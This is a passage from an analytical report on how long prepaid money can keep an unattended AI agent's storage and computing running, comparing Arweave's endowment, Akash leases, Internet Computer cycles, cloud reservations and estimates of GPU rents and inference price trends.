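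New coins have helped pay the miners all along and are nearly used up, which makes this record less reassuring. Arweave's rules allow 66 million coins in total, including 11 million for miners. Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026), a disclosure filing, reports about 65.65 million in circulation in June 2026, which leaves fewer than 350,000 to create. Once those run out, miners will depend on upload fees and, if the fees fall short, on the endowment, which is still untested.

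### Simulating the endowment

Arweave's developers simulated the endowment, according to an account that PermaDAO republished. Each run moved forward one year at a time, changing the cost of storage and the price of the coin, until the endowment was empty or 10,000 years had passed. The program averaged the results of many runs.

The developers assumed that storage costs would fall at only a small fraction of the past rate for disk prices, which averaged about 38% a year. They simulated the coin's price with random changes that averaged zero. When storage costs and the coin's price both stayed constant, the endowment lasted 200 years, the period the fee is meant to cover. When the coin's price moved by up to 30% a year and storage costs fell by about 2% a year, the endowment lasted nearly 2,000 years on average. With a much steadier coin price, the endowment lasted more than 10,000 years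 even when storage costs fell by less than 0.76% a year.

The 2% is four times the official break-even rate, and swings in the coin's price can explain the difference. A coin that is equally likely to gain or lose any amount up to 30% in a year has an average change of zero, but over many years it typically loses about 1.5% a year, for the same reason that variable stock returns reduce retirees' savings. Storage has to get cheaper by that 1.5% plus the original 0.5%, or about 2% a year.

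The developers chose 30% because it resembles the variation in the US stock market, but AR's price has varied far more. Token Terminal's *Arweave* lists a lowest price of $0.30 and a highest of $89.24, almost 300 times as much. If the coin could gain or lose up to 80% in a year, its typical loss would be about 13% a year, and storage would have to get cheaper slightly faster than that for the endowment to last.

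Two other choices make the results look better than they should. The developers reported an average lifetime, which can be very long even if many runs end early, so an uploader can't use it to judge how likely the money is to run out within, say, 50 years. They also assumed that the coin has no tendency to lose value, which excludes the most obvious way for the endowment to fail: people lose interest in Arweave and its coin becomes nearly worthless. The simulation also predates the current pricing system, as the fee was then based on 45 copies and a fixed allowance for power and other running costs.

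### An endowment held in its own coin

Arweave's endowment consists entirely of AR, whereas a university can invest its endowment in bonds and shares whose value doesn't depend on its archive. If fewer people want to upload files to Arweave, miners collect less in fees at the same time as the AR they would draw from the endowment loses value.

A fall in AR's price can greatly reduce how long the fee for a single upload lasts. When AR was at $89.24, relatively few coins covered 200 years of storage. At $7.61, a later price listed by Token Terminal, the same coins would cover only 17 years if the dollar cost of storage had not changed. For them to last forever, that cost would have to fall by about 6% each year. The endowment is shared, so coins from people who paid when AR was cheap can make up some of the shortfall.

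Williams and colleagues reply that they set the break-even rate at 0.5% to leave room for changes in the coin's price, given that storage costs have fallen by an average of 38.5% a year for 50 years. Permaweb Journal adds that the endowment takes coins out of circulation, which should support their price, and that people who want permanent storage prefer a wide margin to a low price. But the same margin has to cover both a fall in the coin's price and a rise in storage costs, and a 50-year average gives too much weight to the decades before 2010.

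The margin may also be smaller than the 200-year figure suggests. Twenty copies of a gibibyte fill about 21.5 gigabytes of disk. At the early 2026 price of $500 for a 24-terabyte drive, that much disk costs 45 cents, or about 11 cents a year if each drive lasts four years. A fee of $5–8 would then pay for roughly 45 to 70 years of disks, with nothing left for electricity, and the break-even rate would be between 1.4% and 2.2% a year. This rough check relies on CoinClear's estimate, and miners may get their drives more cheaply or use them for longer. But the 200-year figure is based on what miners recently accepted in AR, and many of them presumably bought their drives before prices rose.

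### Getting the data back

The fee pays miners to store data but does not cover delivery. The developers left bandwidth out of the cost formula that PermaDAO describes, expecting miners to share data with others who share in return. Most people read files on Arweave through gateways, websites that fetch data from the network and whose operators decide what to show. If the gateways that list an agent's files closed, the files might survive on miners' disks, but someone would have to run the network's software or pay a new gateway to retrieve them.

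The network can also stop. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Arweave network halts block production for over 24 hours* (2026) reported that Arweave added no new blocks for more than a day in February 2026. A halt does not erase the data already on miners' disks, but it prevents new uploads and payments to miners. A longer halt would give miners a reason to use their disks for something else.

Uploaders have little protection if the terms change. According to Blockworks, the British company Minimum Spanning Technologies develops the software but does not control the endowment, and Arweave has no foundation behind it. Miners could adopt new software with different payment rules without a vote of the coin's owners. This lack of central control makes it hard for any single company or official to cancel the arrangement, but it also leaves an uploader whose file disappears with no obvious party to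 hold responsible.

Arweave's supporters do not claim that the network itself will run forever. Permaweb Journal expects a later system to take over the data, much as people have copied old pages from Gopher, an early rival of the web, onto Arweave. The developers argue that the whole dataset will by then be so small by current standards that someone will store it for free. This is plausible if disks keep improving. If they don't, the dataset will still be expensive to copy when the endowment runs low, and volunteers might save only the parts that interest them.

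### Universities, nonprofits and hundred-year plans

Conventional archives charge similar prices for a single payment but base them on different promises.

| Offer | Price | Who has to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Arweave | About $5–8 per gibibyte | Miners, for as long as it pays them |
| Duke University | $7.05 per gigabyte | The university |
| Princeton's 2010 proposal | $6 per gigabyte | The university |
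| WordPress.com's hundred-year plan | $38,000 | The company |

Duke's one-time fee is only 25 times its yearly price, while Arweave's nominally covers 200 years of storage. But Duke's yearly price includes the cost of running a service, and the university has other income if the fee proves too low. Universities also tend to outlive companies. However, they set up these archives for research data, so the funder of a private agent might not be able to use them. They may also guarantee storage for less time than they hope to provide it, as Michigan State does.

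The Permanent Legacy Foundation, a nonprofit, similarly offers the general public dedicated storage for a one-time payment, along with an institution to look after it (*Become a Founding Supporter*). According to its front page, *The Comprehensive Digital Preservation Platform*, new users get one gigabyte free and can name a steward for each archive and a contact who will report their death. These people could notice a problem with a dead funder's files and ask for help, and Arweave has no equivalent to them. The foundation also raises donations, so whether it can keep its promise depends partly on future donors.

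Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, introduced a hundred-year hosting plan in 2023 that covers storage, running a website and keeping its domain name. Registries sell .com names for at most ten years at a time, so the company would have to renew the name repeatedly over the century. The plan costs $38,000, which is more than the agent with $10,000 can afford. It is also expensive for what it provides. In government bonds yielding 2.92% after inflation, the same sum would keep its value and earn about $1,100 a year, far more than most small websites cost to run. The extra money buys the company's promise to keep paying the bills, which is worth nothing if the company fails.

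## Paying ahead for machines to run on

No network sells permanent computing the way Arweave sells permanent storage. Computers have become cheaper over time, as disks have, so a large enough endowment could in principle keep a small server running forever. It would have to be far larger than a storage endowment. A stored file takes up a small part of a disk and costs little to keep until the disk is replaced. A running program takes up memory and processor time that the machine's owner could rent to someone else, and it uses electricity every hour. Arweave charges about $5–8 to keep 20 copies of a gibibyte for a nominal 200 years. At constant prices, a server that costs $1 a day would cost $73,000 over the same period.

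The seller would also struggle to set a price. A file stays the same size, so Arweave can price it on the day of the upload. A program's computing needs depend on what people ask it to do, and some programs would run at full speed forever if nobody limited them.

Computing is also harder to check than storage. Arweave's software can spot-check stored data, but the simplest way to check that a machine ran a program correctly is to run it again on another machine, which means paying twice. Allen and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that take much less work to check than the original computation, but producing one usually takes far more work than the computation did.

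Funders can instead prepay a balance that covers running time. Ordinary cloud companies offer this, and so do two blockchain networks, Akash and the Internet Computer.

### Renting a machine on Akash

Akash is a marketplace where companies and individuals, known as providers, rent out computers. A blockchain records the deals and handles the payments. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes a lease from start to finish:

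1. The customer lists what the program needs, names the highest acceptable price and puts down a deposit of at least about $5.
2. Providers have about five minutes to bid. Bids typically arrive within two.
3. The customer accepts a bid, which creates the lease and fixes the price. The provider reserves the capacity and starts the program.
4. The blockchain adds a block about every six seconds, and with each block the provider earns a small payment from the deposit.
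5. The lease ends when the customer closes it, the provider closes it or the deposit runs out.

The deposit sits in escrow, an account that the network's software controls. The software keeps a running total of what the provider has earned, and the provider withdraws it from time to time, because transferring money every six seconds would overload the blockchain. When the deposit reaches zero, the program stops at once. If the lease ends early, the rest of the deposit goes back to the customer's wallet. If the customer has died, that money can't keep the program running unless someone else can use the wallet.

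Akash fixes the price of a lease in ACT, a credit worth about one US dollar of computing. ACT never expires. Its owner can spend it on leases or convert it into AKT, the network's coin, but cannot sell it or give it away. Until Akash introduced ACT in March 2026, customers paid in AKT, whose price fluctuates, or in stablecoins.

Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash* explains that ACT depends on AKT for its value. If AKT costs $1.14, a customer who wants $1,000 of ACT hands over 877 AKT, which the network holds in reserve. Suppose AKT has fallen to $0.90 by the time the customer spends the ACT. The network then owes providers 1,111 AKT, so it uses the 877 in reserve and creates another 234. The customer still gets $1,000 of computing, but the extra coins dilute everyone else's AKT. If AKT collapsed, providers would have little reason to accept it, and a long-term prepaid balance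 would fail for much the same reason as an Arweave-style endowment.

The network also stops issuing ACT when the reserve is worth less than 90% of the credit outstanding. If the reserve started out equal to that credit, a fall of just over 10% in the price of AKT would trigger a halt. Existing leases keep running during a halt, and customers can top them up with AKT.

The fixed price of an Akash lease doesn't reliably protect the customer from rising costs, because either side can end the lease at any time. If the going rate rises, the provider can close the lease and rent the machine to someone who will pay more. The customer can also move to a cheaper provider if the rate falls, but an unattended program would probably keep paying the old price.

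Until June 2026, a provider could always leave without warning. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation* describes a change that lets customers require between one hour and 30 days' notice, and only providers who agree to those terms can bid. The program keeps running at full price through the notice period. It doesn't restart automatically afterward, so the customer has to reopen the bidding, accept a new offer and send the program's details to the new provider. An agent that ran only on the old machine cannot do this once the machine is gone, so it would have to move during the notice period or rely on somebody else. Akash Network's *Lease Management* lists the reasons a provider can give for leaving, which include planned decommissioning, an unstable program and "unspecified".

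### Topping up and reserving an Akash lease

According to Akash Network's *Akash Mainnet 14*, anyone with money on Akash can add to a program's deposit without gaining control over the program. Agoric's *Akash Lease Management* describes a smart contract that checks a lease's deposit and adds to it when it falls below a set level. Some writers want agents to pay for their own computing, including Xu (2026), who proposes in *The Agent Economy* that they bid for it from their own wallets.

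Customers who pay by card buy credits through a website called Akash Console, which moves money into each program's deposit as needed. It keeps roughly two days' cost there, according to Akash Network's *How funding works*. A customer with $1,000 in credits and a program that costs $1 a day would therefore have only about $2 in escrow. If the website stopped topping up the deposit, the program would close about two days later, with about $998 unspent. A customer who uses a wallet can put the whole sum in escrow, but has to manage the deposit. Akash recommends depositing enough for 30 to 90 days for programs meant to run indefinitely, which assumes that someone will be around to add more.

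Akash customers cannot yet reserve a machine for a fixed term. Akash Network's *Reserved Instances* (2024), still a draft, proposes reservations of three to twelve months, with the full price held in escrow from the start. Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap* includes a newer plan to sell capacity in advance at a fixed price. On November 17, 2026, Overclock Labs, the company behind Akash, announced contracts for future delivery of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models (*Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute*, 2026). Akash's website lists the contracts as "coming soon".

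The network may also change before a deposit made years ahead runs out. Holders of AKT voted in 2026 to abandon Akash's own blockchain and move to Solana, a larger one. Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026), an AI-written news item, reports that 97% voted in favor and that holders will get one new coin for each old one. A deposit that covers 1,000 days would outlast the 24-month move by about nine months. AKT holders will have to send their coins across a one-way bridge, which a dead funder can't do. The move may also affect the coin's value. Daodu (2026), in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*, notes that the coins of the last two projects to make a similar move lost more than 80% of their value.

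### Prepaid programs on the Internet Computer

The Internet Computer is a blockchain that runs whole programs, called canisters. A group of machines runs each program in parallel and agrees on the results, so the program, unlike an Akash lease, does not depend on one provider. Visitors use the program for free, and it pays for its own computing, storage and messages from a balance of credits called cycles.

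A trillion cycles cost about $1, according to *Cycles & Canister Management*, a guide from DFINITY, the foundation that develops the Internet Computer. Customers buy cycles with ICP, the network's coin. Internet Computer's *Cycles management* estimates that a simple program with moderate traffic uses 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cycles a month, or 10 to 50 cents' worth. Storage costs 127,000 cycles per second for each gibibyte, or about four trillion a year. RareSkills' *Canisters pay for storage* converts this to around $5, implying a slightly higher price for cycles than DFINITY's.

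Anyone can add cycles to any program, even one they don't control. The network doesn't warn owners when a balance is low, so they have to watch it themselves or pay a service to do it. Caffeine, a company that builds apps on the network, regularly checks its customers' programs and tops them up, but this depends on Caffeine continuing to do it and the customer continuing to pay.

The network freezes a program when its balance falls below the cost of keeping it idle for a set period. This period, called the freezing threshold, is 30 days unless the owner changes it. A frozen program rejects requests that would change anything, but people can still read its data. If the agent with the online archive kept its records there, visitors could keep looking things up for about a month after the agent had stopped working. Anyone who noticed could unfreeze the program by adding cycles.

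If nobody adds funds, the balance falls to zero and the network permanently deletes the program's code and data, keeping only its identifying number and settings. Owners can set a longer freezing threshold, and the Internet Computer's guide recommends at least 90 days for programs in real use. A longer threshold doesn't add money, but it makes the program freeze earlier, so people have more time to notice and top up the balance.

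The threshold covers a number of days, so the balance it requires grows with the program's memory. In *The cycles is sufficient but frozen in advance*, Haida, a user of the network's forum, described a program that froze with about 0.9 trillion cycles left. Haida's system was supposed to add more when the balance fell below about one trillion, but the program froze before the top-up happened. Another user suggested that the program had started using more memory. At current prices, storing 2.7 gibibytes of data for 30 days takes 0.9 trillion cycles, which would fit that explanation. An agent that keeps adding to its memory could freeze the same way, even with money in its account and an automatic top-up that worked when the funder last tested it.

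A program's controllers are the people or programs with the right to manage it, which includes changing or deleting it. By default, the only controller is the person who created it. If that person dies and nobody else has the key, the program runs until its cycles are gone, and nobody can fix its bugs or update it when an outside service changes.

Few AI models are practical to run inside such a program. The network cancels any update that exceeds a fixed running time and undoes its effects, according to the Internet Computer Wiki's *Dealing with cycles limit exceeded errors*. Developers can split a long calculation into many steps, which may be enough for a small model that sorts short messages. But a large language model does billions of calculations for each token, and every machine in the group would have to repeat them all. Memory is less of a problem, because a model with a billion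 parameters takes up about a gibibyte, which costs around $5 a year to store.

An agent on the Internet Computer would therefore normally send its questions to a model that runs elsewhere. The Internet Computer's programs can call outside web servers for an additional charge in cycles, according to its learning site. But the agent also has to pay the model company, and it can't use cycles for that.

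### Running programs from permanent storage

AO is a computing system built on Arweave. It stores each program, and every message the program receives, on Arweave's permanent ledger. A program that receives the same messages in the same order always ends up in the same state, so anyone with a computer can work out its current state by replaying the messages, even if no machine has been running the program in the meantime.

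Arweave's one-time fee doesn't cover this replaying. Arweave's *Motivation*, a page for developers, says that AO is a separate layer and that miners earn their rewards for storage. The money for a run has to come from someone who wants the result, from coins the program holds, or from an operator who absorbs the cost in the hope of earning something later. The cost grows with the program's history, unless someone has saved a recent copy of its state to start from.

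An agent without a funder could sit idle on AO until somebody paid for another run, like the frozen agent that Hu and Fangting imagine. The record would need to include every output from the agent's AI model, because the model may produce a different output next time or may have been retired. An archive that needs daily checks would still need someone to pay for a run every day.

### Ordinary cloud companies

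Most small servers run on ordinary cloud services, which usually charge a card after the customer has used the machine. Akamai's *Understanding how billing works* explains that the company automatically charges the customer's default payment method when it issues an invoice, and also accepts one-time payments. Large cloud companies have long sold one-year and three-year reservations that customers can pay for in full upfront. These usually cover the machine but not its traffic or extra storage, which are billed monthly. If the card stops working, the company could suspend the account over an unpaid bill of a few dollars, even though the funder has already paid the main cost.

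Large customers can secure machines for longer. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* reports that the AI company Cohere agreed in October 2026 to use one supplier's GPUs for five years. Such a contract depends on two companies that can negotiate, pay and sue. Smaller buyers get shorter commitments. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers schedule reserved capacity up to 120 days ahead. Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team* describes GPU reservations that last for a set period and need Google's approval. SF Compute sells GPU time for delivery months ahead and lets buyers resell what they don't use. In its example, the customer stays six months ahead by buying another month every month, which again requires someone to keep buying.

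| | Akash | Internet Computer | Ordinary cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest term payable in advance | As long as the deposit lasts, but the provider can leave with at most 30 days' notice | As long as the cycles last | Usually one to three years; five or more by negotiation |
| Who can top it up | Anyone with money on Akash | Anyone with cycles | Normally someone with access to the account |
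| Who can end it | The customer or the provider | The program's controllers | The customer or the company |
| What happens to the data | Anything kept only on that machine is likely to be lost | Readable while the program is frozen, then deleted | The company deletes it some time after suspending the account |
| GPUs | Yes, but few | Not among the services that cycles pay for | Yes, including reserved ones |

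The two blockchain networks are better suited to a program whose funder has died, because strangers can keep it running without a password or a company's permission. Ordinary companies are better for AI because they have the GPUs. TokenPost, citing the research firm Messari, reports that the average number of GPUs in use on Akash fell by 57% to 84 in the first quarter of 2026, and that the number available fell by more than half. An agent that runs its own model usually needs to rent a GPU, unlike one that calls a model company's API.

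### What $1,000 buys

How long a $1,000 deposit would keep a small program running depends heavily on the service. Akash gives $1 a day as an example cost. The table's figures for ordinary hosting are based on $5 to $10 a month, a typical price for a small server. None of the figures include payments to an AI company.

| Service | Price | How long $1,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Akash, example program | $1 a day | 2.7 years |
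| Akash, average lease in early 2026 | $4.83 a day | 207 days |
| Ordinary small server | $5–10 a month | 8 to 17 years |
| Internet Computer, simple program | $0.10–0.63 a month | 130 to 830 years |

The average Akash lease costs more than the example because some customers rent GPUs. At $4.50 an hour, the price in SF Compute's example, $1,000 would rent one GPU for just over nine days.

The Internet Computer appears to be an inexpensive way to keep a program running for a long time. Its cover is in the hundreds, higher than almost any investment return or fall in prices could provide elsewhere. But the simple program behind that estimate does much less than a server, and the network has been running only since 2021. It could also start charging more cycles for the same work, which would make every existing balance run out sooner. A funder can reasonably conclude that something else will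 probably fail before the money runs out.

Akash's example costs three to six times as much as an ordinary small server, though the two may not be the same size. Allen and colleagues found that decentralized AI services in general still lack rigorous cost comparisons with centralized ones, so it isn't safe to assume that a blockchain makes a machine cheaper.

Finding a cheap server matters more to the funder of an agent that is mostly idle. If inference costs a dollar an hour around the clock, a server at $1 a day adds about 4% to the bill. If the agent calls its model for just an hour a day, the same server doubles the bill, and $10,000 lasts about 14 years at constant prices, compared with 27 if the server were free. With a server that costs $100 a year, the money would last about 21 years.

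### How long leases last in practice

Nobody appears to have published how long individual Akash leases last or how often providers leave, although the blockchain records when every lease starts and ends. According to TokenPost, customers started 43,540 leases in the first quarter of 2026, or about 484 a day, and an average of 583 were active at a time. The average number active should equal the number started each day multiplied by their average length in days, so the average lease lasted roughly 1.2 days.

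The average is a poor guide to how long a lease can last, because many customers rent a machine for a test or a single job. The totals would be the same if 500 leases ran for the whole quarter and the other 43,000 or so lasted about four hours each. Still, the totals show that only a small minority of the leases customers start are long, which means few people have tested whether an Akash lease can run unattended for years.

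Leases seem to end unexpectedly more often because the customer's deposit runs out than because the provider closes them. Akash describes closures by providers as rare, while Akash Network's *Escrow Balance Alerts in Akash Console* lists unexpectedly losing leases when deposits run out as one of users' primary issues. According to Murty's *Automatic Escrow Top-Up*, programs often went offline this way without warning in Akash's early days. Customers tended to blame the provider, as Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024) notes. Since June 2026, Akash has shown customers the reason for each closure, so it should eventually be possible to count the causes.

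A large deposit removes the most common cause of shutdown and leaves the provider's departure as the main risk. The average number of active providers fell from 63 to 58 in the first quarter of 2026, or about 8%. If providers kept leaving at that rate, a given provider would have a 72% chance of remaining active after a year and a 40% chance after 1,000 days, which is how long $1,000 lasts at $1 a day. The true departure rate could be lower, since the network may not keep shrinking, or higher, since new arrivals offset some departures in the count. The program would therefore probably need a second provider, and someone to arrange it, before it had spent its deposit with the first.

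## Which price of AI inference applies, and how fast it falls

For an agent that runs around the clock, how long the $10,000 lasts depends mainly on the price of inference. People who say computing is getting cheaper may mean GPU rents, the price of a particular model, or the price of a given level of performance from the cheapest model that provides it. In 2026, GPU rents rose and the prices of existing models hardly changed. The price of a given level of performance fell steeply by one estimate, but by another it did not change from January to July. An unattended agent may be affected by only one of these trends, and the funder largely decides which one when setting it up.

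### GPU rents

An agent with its own model could rent a GPU such as Nvidia's H100, which was released in 2022 and has a fairly long price record. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines hourly prices from large cloud companies, smaller GPU clouds and marketplaces. The H100's index price fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, or about 30% a year.

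Contract prices have fallen much less. According to SemiAnalysis, the middle half of them ran from $2.70 to $3.40 in early 2023, from $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, and from $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026. The midpoint rose 41% in the last six months but was still 21% below its 2023 level, a fall of less than 8% a year. The composite index barely moved while contract prices were climbing, but on-demand H100s were sold out from February, so the steady quoted price was little help to new customers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage to a surge in demand for Anthropic's models and for open ones such as Kimi K2.5, and to newly funded AI companies looking for GPUs.

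Other index makers also found that rents rose in 2026, though by different amounts. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, the founder of the price-data company Silicon Data said that rents for all the main chips fell in 2025 and had since risen 15–20%. Ornn, which runs a market in computing time, reports in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that rent for the A100, a chip from 2020, rose 20% between March and September. Using Ornn's data, the venture capital firm a16z put the increase from January to late October at about 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, its successor.

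Rents also change quickly. Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). An agent that needed a new lease that week would have paid 22% more than a month earlier.

Advertised prices are usually higher than the prices people pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, or 29% more. The two samples cover different companies, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the discount. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), an article on Akash's website, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour for on-demand rentals and $2.73 on Akash itself. An agent that stayed with an expensive provider could pay more than four times as much as one that shopped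 around.

The newest rental figures are mixed. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put two of Nvidia's newer chips at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour in late November, and the H100 and H200 also rose that week. But brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on rented capacity, which could bring rents down (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Better data should follow, because S&P Global began publishing 16 daily prices for four Nvidia chips on December 1, including prices per hour and per million output tokens, according to 吳 (2026), *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*.

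### Rents and better chips

Over the long run, the hardware needed for the same computing performance has become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate by Robi Rahman that this cost falls by 30% a year. But the title of Rahman's analysis describes a yearly gain of around 30% in performance per dollar, which would reduce the cost by only about 23% a year.

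Both figures describe what happens as better chips replace older ones. An agent that keeps renting an H100 gains only if H100 owners cut their rents to compete with newer chips, and in a shortage they don't have to.

Moving to a newer chip doesn't always lower the cost either. Ornn calculated the cost of producing a million output tokens on different GPUs at September 2026 rents. For Llama-2-70B, an older model, it was $0.26 on an H100 and $0.16 on the newer B200, although the B200 cost about twice as much per hour. For gpt-oss-120b, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, the old A100 was cheapest at $0.12, compared with $0.27 for the H100. The A100 and H100 figures for that model come from different software set-ups, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

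These costs also apply only if the GPU is busy all the time, as it might be at a company serving thousands of customers. A single agent would leave it idle for most of each hour and still pay the full rent. If the agent produced 100,000 tokens an hour on an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour, it would pay $27.40 per million tokens, about a hundred times Ornn's figure. Most small agents would pay much less by buying tokens from a company that hosts the same open model.

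An agent that rents its own GPU needs a forecast of rents over several years. Ornn estimates what rentals of up to five years would cost if signed now, and derives from them an average rent for the fourth and fifth years. For the H100, this is 47% of the current monthly rate, or a log rate of decline of about 0.19 a year. The rate is 0.28 for the H200 and 0.08 for the A100. These prices are analysts' estimates, and nobody is offering to rent at them. Part of the apparent fall may be a discount for committing to a long contract.

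### The price of a single model

Most agents call a model over the internet and pay for each token. The same-model price is the price of one such model, followed over time. For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 text and code models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. Zhu combined input and output prices by assuming that a customer sends three tokens for each one received.

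Zhu's simplest index uses the ratio of new price to old price for each listing that appears in two consecutive months. The geometric mean of these ratios is the price change for that month, so a listing that doubles in price cancels out one that halves. The index is the product of these monthly changes. A new model has no earlier price, so it doesn't affect the index until its second month.

From January 2025 to July 2026, this index fell about 7% a year (a log rate of 0.07). A similar index that follows each listing over its whole life fell at the same rate and was practically flat in the first seven months of 2026. Between July and August 2026, 72% of the 203 models that Zhu could compare kept exactly the same price. In their own data, Gundlach and colleagues had found only one case of a company changing the price of an existing proprietary model. AI companies mostly compete by releasing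 better models at similar prices rather than by cutting the prices of old ones.

Even 0.07 may be too optimistic for an agent that depends on one model. When a cheap host stops offering an old open model, the agent has to find another host, which may charge more. Zhu's index would not count that as a price rise, because it compares only listings that are still available. Gundlach and colleagues removed several apparent price rises of this kind. That made sense for a study of technical progress, but an agent tied to the old model would have to pay the higher price.

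The index also gives a little-used model as much weight as a popular one. Zhu could check how much this matters only for 56 models in 2025, using records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many model providers. Their same-model prices rose at a log rate of 0.24 a year without weighting by use and 0.18 with it, though the weighted result is too uncertain to rule out a fall. A funder would be prudent to assume that a particular model's price will not fall. Posted prices are not adjusted for inflation, so any fall should go into the lifetime formula with a return that is also unadjusted.

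### The price of a given level of performance

The fixed-capability price is the price of reaching a given level of performance with whichever model does it most cheaply. It can fall even when the same-model price is flat. Suppose a model that scores 50 on some test costs $2 per million tokens, and six months later a new model that scores 70 also costs $2. Neither model's price has changed, but a customer who needs only a score of 50 can probably now find it for less.

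Zhu estimated something close to it across the whole market. The first step was to combine 4,605 scores on public benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one capability number for each of 782 models. Zhu then fitted this equation to the prices:

log(price) = α + β · capability + δ for the month

Here β is how much more customers are charged for extra capability, and δ is how high or low prices are in a given month for what the models can do. The monthly change in δ gives the price index. Zhu refitted the equation on overlapping 13-month periods because β fell as capable models became common.

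This index fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year from January 2025 to July 2026, or about 40% a year, roughly seven times as fast as the same-model price. The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year over that period, but the models on sale became more capable. At the going price of capability, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year, which leaves a net fall of 0.51. An agent that kept calling the same model would not have benefited from the improvement.

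The 95% interval around that rate runs from 0.11 to 0.89, and the estimate also varies with the method. Zhu tried three ways of allowing for errors in the capability scores, and repeated each after removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training. Removing those benchmarks hardly changed the models' ranking, but it changed the distances between models, which the price index depends on. The six resulting rates range from 0.34 to 0.89, and two of their intervals include zero.

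The fall was also far from steady. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index rose by a net 0.05, though the interval runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. An agent with a cover of 1.14 years could spend half its money during a standstill like this.

### Epoch AI's estimate

The research group Epoch AI estimates a much faster fall in price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize a study that calculated the cheapest way, at different dates, to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The study considered different models and different settings of the same model, such as how long it may reason before answering.

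On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year, a log rate of about 2.6. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

For an agent with a fixed job, the average matters less than how the rate changes over time. The cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until others catch up. If the archive agent needs only abilities that cheap models have had for years, most of the steep fall has already happened. If it is supposed to run for ten years, those abilities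 will for most of that time be older than any for which there is price evidence, because companies have sold this kind of inference for only about five years.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern among models sold between April 2024 and October 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price. For the best combinations of price and performance, the cost of a given result fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The 1.7-fold fall is a log rate of 0.53, close to Zhu's figure for the whole market.

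### What makes inference cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the price decline. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, so hosts compete and can't charge much more than their costs. The decline for open models should therefore come mostly from better technology. Dividing it by the improvement in hardware leaves the part due to better algorithms, including smaller models that do the same work. If prices fall faster across all models, including closed ones, the difference may come from competition.

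| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Competition and other causes | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The last three columns multiply to give the total, apart from rounding. The algorithm figures are less certain than they look, because the interval for science runs from 1.5 to 6.8 and the hardware figure is the long-run 30% rather than the actual change in rents over the same months. If Rahman's 30% refers to performance per dollar, algorithms account for a factor of about 3.5 instead of 3.2.

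Separating these causes is useful because some may stop while others continue. Competition can lower a price only until it reaches cost. Hardware has recently pushed prices up. If rents rose by 35% in a year while algorithms improved threefold, the cost of a given result would still fall by more than half. An agent has to change models to get most of the algorithmic improvement, though better software can also make an old model somewhat cheaper to run.

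### Why the estimates differ

On a common scale, the estimates are far apart:

| Price | Period | Yearly fall | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | 0.07 |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 0.51 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest science scores | 2024 to 2025 | 41% | 0.53 |
| Epoch AI, a score first reached two years earlier | Three years to 2026 | 79% | 1.5 |
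| Gundlach and colleagues, best price for a given result | 2024 to 2025 | 80–90% | 1.6–2.3 |
| Epoch AI, average | Three years to 2026 | 92% | 2.6 |

Much of the gap arises because Zhu covered the whole market, including expensive models that few careful buyers would choose, while Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach each score. That can't be the only reason, because when Zhu followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still fell at a log rate of only 0.46 or 0.84, depending on the level.

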